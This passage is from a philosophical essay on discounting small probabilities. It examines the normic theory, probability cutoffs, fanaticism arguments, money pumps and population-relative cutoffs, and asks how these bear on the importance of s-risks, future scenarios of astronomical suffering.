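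They also object that the theory lets people ignore risks that they could easily deal with. Diabetes, Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are all abnormal but treatable. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient has typical symptoms, it would take more explanation if she were healthy than if she were ill. If a traveller has no symptoms or known tick bites, early Lyme disease would need a good deal of explanation, and Smith thinks she may ignore it when she books a trip. If she finds evidence of a bite, she may have to take it into account.

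Their last objection concerns severity. Very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are unusual in building materials, but they also do the most harm. Smith replies that knowing the average level is low doesn't make a high level in one batch of concrete call for explanation, though it would if, for example, the batch had already passed a thorough test. But he accepts that the theory can allow people to ignore extremely severe possibilities, and he thinks it should. In his example, a shopper choosing between two grocery shops should decide by distance and price, even though the route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings and so carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car and indirectly starting a nuclear war.

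Few people would disagree about the shopper, but the example doesn't show that the war can be ignored because it is abnormal. The war is also extremely improbable, so most probability cutoffs would exclude it too. An example that favored Smith's view over probability cutoffs would have to involve a severe outcome that is abnormal but fairly likely, such as the disaster in the table, a one in 1,000 chance of losing a million units. Smith's view would permit skipping the precaution there to save one unit, which seems much harder to defend.

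### Applying the test to s-risks

The abnormality of a chain of events is the sum of the extra explanation each step needs, given the steps before it. A step that needs no special explanation adds nothing, so dividing a story into more steps doesn't by itself make it easier to ignore, whereas it can when the steps' probabilities are multiplied.

The last step towards an incidental s-risk is the easiest to explain. If a rich civilisation runs vast numbers of minds that can suffer, and ignores their suffering because that is convenient, nobody who knows about factory farming would need a special explanation. Neither answer to whether computer minds can suffer is clearly the more normal one. The spread of humans or machines far beyond Earth is the hardest step to judge. Someone who agrees with Tyler Cowen that there is no economic reason to live on other planets will say that this spread needs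 explaining. Someone impressed by the history of technology may say that a permanent halt needs explaining just as much. By Smith's rule for alternatives, either the spread or the halt must have degree 0, and both may.

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that the theory handles this kind of case badly. Electricity, cars and computers changed the world radically, and people should sometimes expect radical change. A ranking by normality would rate some such changes as high risks and others as low ones, for reasons unrelated to how likely they are. It also questions whether the need for explanation tracks abnormality, since an abnormal event in an already abnormal situation may need no special explanation. This is a serious difficulty for applying the theory to s-risks, because nearly all of them would happen in a world very unlike the present one.

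An agential s-risk seems more abnormal. Cruel rulers are common enough in history that cruelty itself needs little explanation, but a single tyranny that spread through space and never ended would need an explanation of what prevented every revolt, rival and succession crisis. Technology that removes all threats to the ruler could explain this, but the outcome is more abnormal because it needs such an explanation.

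The oddest result is that natural s-risks could be the least abnormal of the three kinds, although Baumann worries about them least. If animals live on many planets, hunger, disease and predation there would need no special explanation, because they are normal on the only inhabited planet anyone has studied. No one knows whether such animals exist, but it isn't obvious that their existence would need more explaining than their absence. Baumann's reasons for worrying less about natural s-risks concern evidence and probability, and the ranking by abnormality leaves out probability.

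These verdicts would change with the evidence. Factory farming already has something like the effect of the traveller's tick bite, because it makes mass suffering through indifference easier to explain. The first permanent settlement on another planet, or the first computer that clearly suffered, would have a similar effect, and people might then have to consider a risk that they may now ignore. Such evidence usually comes soon enough for Lyme disease, since doctors can treat it after the symptoms appear, but it may come too late for an s-risk that consists of conditions that last a very long time once they set in.

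## Objections to having any cutoff

Some philosophers think any cutoff is a mistake, whatever its size and whichever probability it applies to. Their objections matter a great deal for s-risks, because without a cutoff a person can't dismiss scenarios with far more suffering just because their probability is far below one in a thousand.

### A long series of small steps

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps she has less than a one in 10^21 chance of living for 10^50,000 years, and she dies shortly afterwards.

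The story also works for harms. Start with the certainty that 1,000 people will suffer for a year. At each step, multiply the number of victims by ten and lower the probability by a thousandth of itself. The argument then has three premises:

- Ten times as many victims always outweigh a 0.1 per cent fall in probability, so each step makes things worse.
- If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
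- Enough steps will take the probability below any number, however small.

It follows that a tiny chance of enough victims is worse than the certain suffering of the 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept this conclusion reckless and people who reject the opening premise timid. The third option is to deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable.

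Anyone with a cutoff is timid. If the cutoff is one in a million, the first 13,808 steps each make things worse, and the next one takes the probability just below the cutoff. The danger is then ignored, and would be even if that step had multiplied the victims by a trillion. Wilkinson defends a general principle that rules this out, Minimal Tradeoffs. Rethink Priorities explains it as the claim that some fixed exchange of a slightly lower probability for a much larger payoff always improves a bet. A person with a cutoff must accept that an exchange worth making at 50 per cent stops being worth making at one in a million.

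*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a recent forum post, defends the cutoff by proposing to add up the small changes in probability and stop trading when the total takes the ticket below the cutoff. It would also let the weight of a probability shrink smoothly to zero, which removes the sudden jump at the cutoff. If, for illustration, a person subtracts one in a million from every probability, a one in 500,000 risk loses half its weight, but a one in 1,000 s-risk loses only a thousandth. But the woman with a cutoff of one in a million still accepts thousands of swaps and ends up with roughly a one in a million chance of survival, so she almost certainly dies too. Beckstead and Thomas make the same complaint about cutoffs in general, since a long shot just above the cutoff is hardly more sensible than one just below it.

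The series is less troubling if the number of victims has a limit. If the universe could hold at most 10^30 victims, the series would reach that limit after 27 tenfold steps, when the probability would still be 97 per cent. For the probability to fall to one in a million in equal steps, each step would have to increase the number of victims by less than half a per cent. It is much less obvious that such a small increase outweighs a 0.1 per cent fall in probability. Someone who accepts a cutoff can therefore resist the argument about s-risks more easily than the argument about the devil, but still has to ignore a danger to 10^30 victims if its probability is just below the cutoff.

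### The costs of being timid or reckless

Timid views make the importance of a risk depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose an s-risk on Earth has a probability of one in 10 million, and a tail discounter has a cutoff of one in a million. If such suffering could happen nowhere else, she ignores the risk. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that suffering on the same scale exists in distant galaxies, outcomes that bad are no longer in the tail, and she must count the risk on Earth.

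Other timid views put a limit on how bad suffering can be. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads makes 10^10 people suffer for a year and tails gives one person an enjoyable day. In the second, heads makes 10^80 people suffer and tails gives the person two enjoyable days. If the badness of suffering has almost reached its limit at 10^10 people, the extra enjoyable day makes the second gamble better. A cutoff doesn't have this consequence, because heads and tails are both far too probable to ignore.

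Recklessness has stranger results when the stakes can be infinite. If a small enough chance of a large enough finite harm is worse than any sure harm, the same chance of infinite suffering must be worse still. Beckstead and Thomas describe a society that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia. A society equally reckless about avoiding harm would keep guarding against infinite suffering, even though it was almost sure that such suffering was impossible. Neither society could make a finite s-risk with a probability of one in 1,000 its main concern.

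Beckstead and Thomas are unsure how much this would change decisions today. An infinite outcome may be equally likely whatever a person does, and a flourishing civilisation may be best placed to deal with infinite stakes. Even so, the main reason to prevent an ordinary disaster would become the effect on a remote infinite possibility, which is hard to accept.

Uncertainty about ethics can also make a person's preferences reckless. Suppose she has a little credence in a theory that sets no limit on how bad suffering can be, and much more in theories that do set one. Beckstead and Thomas show that her overall preferences must be reckless if she combines the theories by expected utility and prefers an option whenever some of them favour it and none opposes it. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, but then she would be ignoring her doubts about it.

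### Ignoring small differences

Real choices are rarely between a certainty and one tiny chance. A voter's candidate already has some chance of winning, and a donation slightly changes a risk that exists anyway. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who want to avoid fanaticism should therefore ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities. He then shows that nobody can do this consistently.

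Here is an invented version of his argument. A raffle has a million tickets, one of which will win, and the world will contain a million units of suffering whatever happens. Someone offers a deal for each ticket in turn. It removes one unit of suffering for certain, but adds 1,000,001 units if that ticket wins. A person who ignores differences of one in a million accepts, because the benefit is certain and the danger counts for nothing. After all million deals, the world will contain

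1,000,000 − 1,000,000 + 1,000,001 = 1,000,001 units

whichever ticket wins. The person preferred every deal to refusing it and ended up with a world that is certain to be worse.

Tarsney's proof assumes that people should prefer a sure better outcome to a sure worse one, that their preferences shouldn't run in a circle, and that every outcome could be worse. He thinks the ban on circles is the easiest assumption to deny, but that denying it is still a serious drawback. The drawback would be less severe because the circle can be very long. Someone who ignores differences in probability below one in 10^15 never has preferences that run in a circle of fewer than 10^15 steps. A person could instead deny the first assumption by saying that beyond a trillion long, miserable lives, extra suffering still makes the world worse but makes no difference to decisions under risk. Tarsney finds this view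 implausible, and it would give an s-risk with 10^20 victims no more weight than one with a trillion.

Tail discounting passes his test, but only because it still counts small differences in the middle of the range, such as a donor's effect on a one in 1,000 s-risk. He also describes quantile discounting, which ignores them. It compares two options percentile by percentile and disregards an advantage that appears in too few percentiles. It would dismiss a donation that lowers the probability of an s-risk by one in 10 billion, however likely the s-risk was, and it leads to the circle.

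He himself suggests that people who find fanaticism absurd may have no settled preference in such cases. In the raffle, they could accept deal after deal, treat each acceptance as a commitment, and refuse the last one because it would leave them certain to be worse off than at the start. This avoids a certain loss, but after 999,999 deals they face 1,000,002 units of suffering unless the one remaining ticket wins. On this view, one donor could fund work to reduce s-risks and another could decline without either being irrational.

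### Whose risk the cutoff applies to

Stefánsson and Lundgren begin by observing that no single cutoff suits every population. If each person in a village of 100 had a one in 10,000 lifetime risk of death, that risk would most likely kill nobody. The philosopher Martin Peterson assumes no one doubts that a risk of one in 10^12 is negligible, but in a population of 10^20 it would kill about 100 million people. A defensible cutoff must therefore depend on a context that someone has to choose.

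Suppose a new chemical creates a one in 10,000 chance of a death in each of 50,000 districts. If every district applies Buffon's cutoff, they all ignore the risk, although the chance of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 = 0.993.

If a national regulator applies the cutoff instead, the risk counts. But the regulator must also consider later generations and other chemicals that people will introduce, and nobody can calculate all that. So the cutoff either lets people ignore an almost certain death or requires knowledge they don't have.

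A cutoff that requires a survey of every risk saves no effort, which weakens the most practical defence of having one. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), Matthew Adler argues that only policymakers' limited reasoning could justify a cutoff. Defenders could adjust the cutoff to each decision. Martin Smith makes a similar move, and Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* (2023) that such a rule tells people little more than to exclude whatever they think they should exclude.

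The dilemma is a bigger problem for people who dismiss s-risks than for people who count them. A credence of one in 1,000 in s-risks already covers the whole future, so the wide view doesn't change it. A sceptic who gives s-risks a probability of one in 10 million has to consider other catastrophes too. If there were a million independent catastrophes of that probability, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 9.5 per cent, and ignoring each of them would mean ignoring that whole chance. This is a reason to give s-risks their share of attention among remote catastrophes, but not to treat them as special.

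### Dominated choices and sure losses

As Martin Smith admits, any cutoff can rank a plainly worse option as equal to a better one. Stefánsson and Lundgren give the example of two playground paints that are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If such a child was unlikely enough to visit, a committee using a cutoff would rank the paints as equal.

Breaking ties by full expected value solves this case. Rethink Priorities gives a harder one, in which a person can choose one of two free missile launchers to fire at an asteroid that threatens the Earth. One has a one in a billion chance of success and the other one in 2 billion. To choose the better launcher, the person must use probabilities that the cutoff treats as zero. Rethink Priorities asks why, if those probabilities are good enough for choosing between launchers, they aren't good enough for deciding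 whether to fire at all. A defender can compare them to goal difference in a football league, which matters only when two teams have equal points. This rule is consistent, but it doesn't explain why avoiding a sure cost of one cent should always outrank the chance of saving the Earth.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that together guarantee a loss. Kosonen thinks one kind, the Independence Money Pump, presents "a difficult challenge" for people who discount small probabilities. It concerns the principle of independence, under which someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a 1 per cent chance of X to a 1 per cent chance of Y, all else equal.

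A cutoff can break this principle. In an invented example, a donor has a cutoff of one in a million. A company has a 1 per cent chance of building a machine, which would then have a one in 100,000 chance of causing astronomical suffering unless someone pays $100 for a safeguard. The donor knows of no other source of astronomical suffering and has signed a contract to pay for the safeguard if the company builds the machine.

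1. Today, the probability that the machine exists and causes the suffering is 0.01 × 0.00001, or one in 10 million. She ignores it, so the contract looks like an expected loss of $1, and she pays 50 cents to cancel it.
2. If the company builds the machine, the risk becomes one in 100,000. That is above her cutoff, so she buys the safeguard for $100 after all.

Whether or not the company builds the machine, she has lost 50 cents for nothing. She could avoid this by foreseeing that she will want the safeguard later and keeping the contract. Or she could resolve never to buy it back, but then she would have to ignore a one in 100,000 risk that she should count under her own cutoff. The example would fail for a tail discounter who already gave equally bad suffering a probability of one in 1,000, since she would count the machine's risk from the start.

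The loss of 50 cents is trivial, but some s-risks have the same structure. Their probability is low today because several things would have to happen first, and it would rise if the early steps took place. Someone who ignores such a risk now can expect to want precautions later, when they may cost much more or come too late.

### If cutoffs fail, and if they stand

If these objections succeed, a one in 1,000 chance of an s-risk with 10^20 victims counts in full, with an expected toll of 10^17. A scenario with a probability of one in 10^20 also counts in full, and its expected toll is larger if it would have more than 10^37 victims. That many victims may be physically possible. Tarsney quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. If all those lives were miserable, the expected toll at a probability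 of one in 10^20 would be 10^32.

The table compares the two scenarios under three rules. The last row uses the view that victims beyond a trillion make no difference to a decision.

| Rule | 1 in 1,000 chance of 10^20 victims | 1 in 10^20 chance of 10^52 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a cutoff | 10^17 | 10^32 |
| Tail discounting, cutoff of one in a million | 10^17 | 1 |
| Weight limited at 10^12 victims | 10^9 | 0.00000001 |

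Without a cutoff or a limit, the remote scenario outweighs the likelier one by a factor of 10^15, and an adviser would have to recommend work on a scenario with almost no evidence behind it. With a cutoff, the likelier s-risk keeps its full weight and the remote scenario adds one victim, because the tail discounter treats it as no worse than the s-risk that already counts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes a similar position on extinction. It supports counting the one in 100,000 reduction in risk that $1 billion of AI safety work might buy, but not funding a project that lowers the risk by one in 10^20.

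Like a cutoff, a limit on how many victims count separates the two scenarios. But the limit reduces the weight of the likelier s-risk by a factor of 100 million, so people who think that every additional victim matters equally have more reason to prefer the cutoff, despite the objections to it.

### What surviving a cutoff leaves open

Someone whose credence in an s-risk is above the cutoff has to weigh it against other things, but that doesn't make it the most important thing to work on. The forum post puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about one in 100, which hardly any proposed cutoff would exclude. People wear seat belts because doing so is easy and effective, but few make road safety their life's work.

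An s-risk has much larger stakes than most ordinary causes. If it would have 10^20 victims, lowering its probability by one in 10^20 spares one victim in expectation, so even work that barely lowers the probability could do more expected good than work on most ordinary causes. The main causes that could compete with it are other risks to the whole future, such as human extinction, which also pass most cutoffs.

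Suppose that extinction has a probability of one in 100 and that $1 billion would cut that by a hundredth, a reduction of one in 10,000. Suppose also that an s-risk has a probability of one in 1,000 and that the same money would cut that by only a thousandth, a reduction of one in a million, because people understand the risk less well. The money would then reduce the probability of extinction by a hundred times as much, so spending it on the s-risk would do more good only if the s-risk were more than a hundred times as bad as extinction.

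How much worse an s-risk is than extinction depends on how much weight a person gives to suffering. Someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering may expect a good future if nothing goes wrong. Extinction would cost her all the happiness in that future. Replacing that happiness with an equal amount of misery would be about twice as bad, so she should fund work on extinction if it is much more likely. Someone who cares almost only about suffering might see little loss in extinction and think the s-risk thousands of times worse. The two could agree on every probability and use the same cutoff but fund different work.

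Severity matters as well as probability. A future with far more victims, or far more intense suffering, could be a hundred times as bad as extinction, even to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. Halving the suffering in a catastrophe is worth as much as halving its probability, so work to make an s-risk less severe might do more good than work to prevent it.

The answer would also change as funding grew. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* assumes 10^24 future people and a cost of $4,000 to save a life with bednets. A person who maximises expected value should then choose any use of $4,000 that lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 10^24 over bednets. If the best organisations already had all the money they could use, someone with a cutoff would switch to bednets much sooner than the maximiser would.
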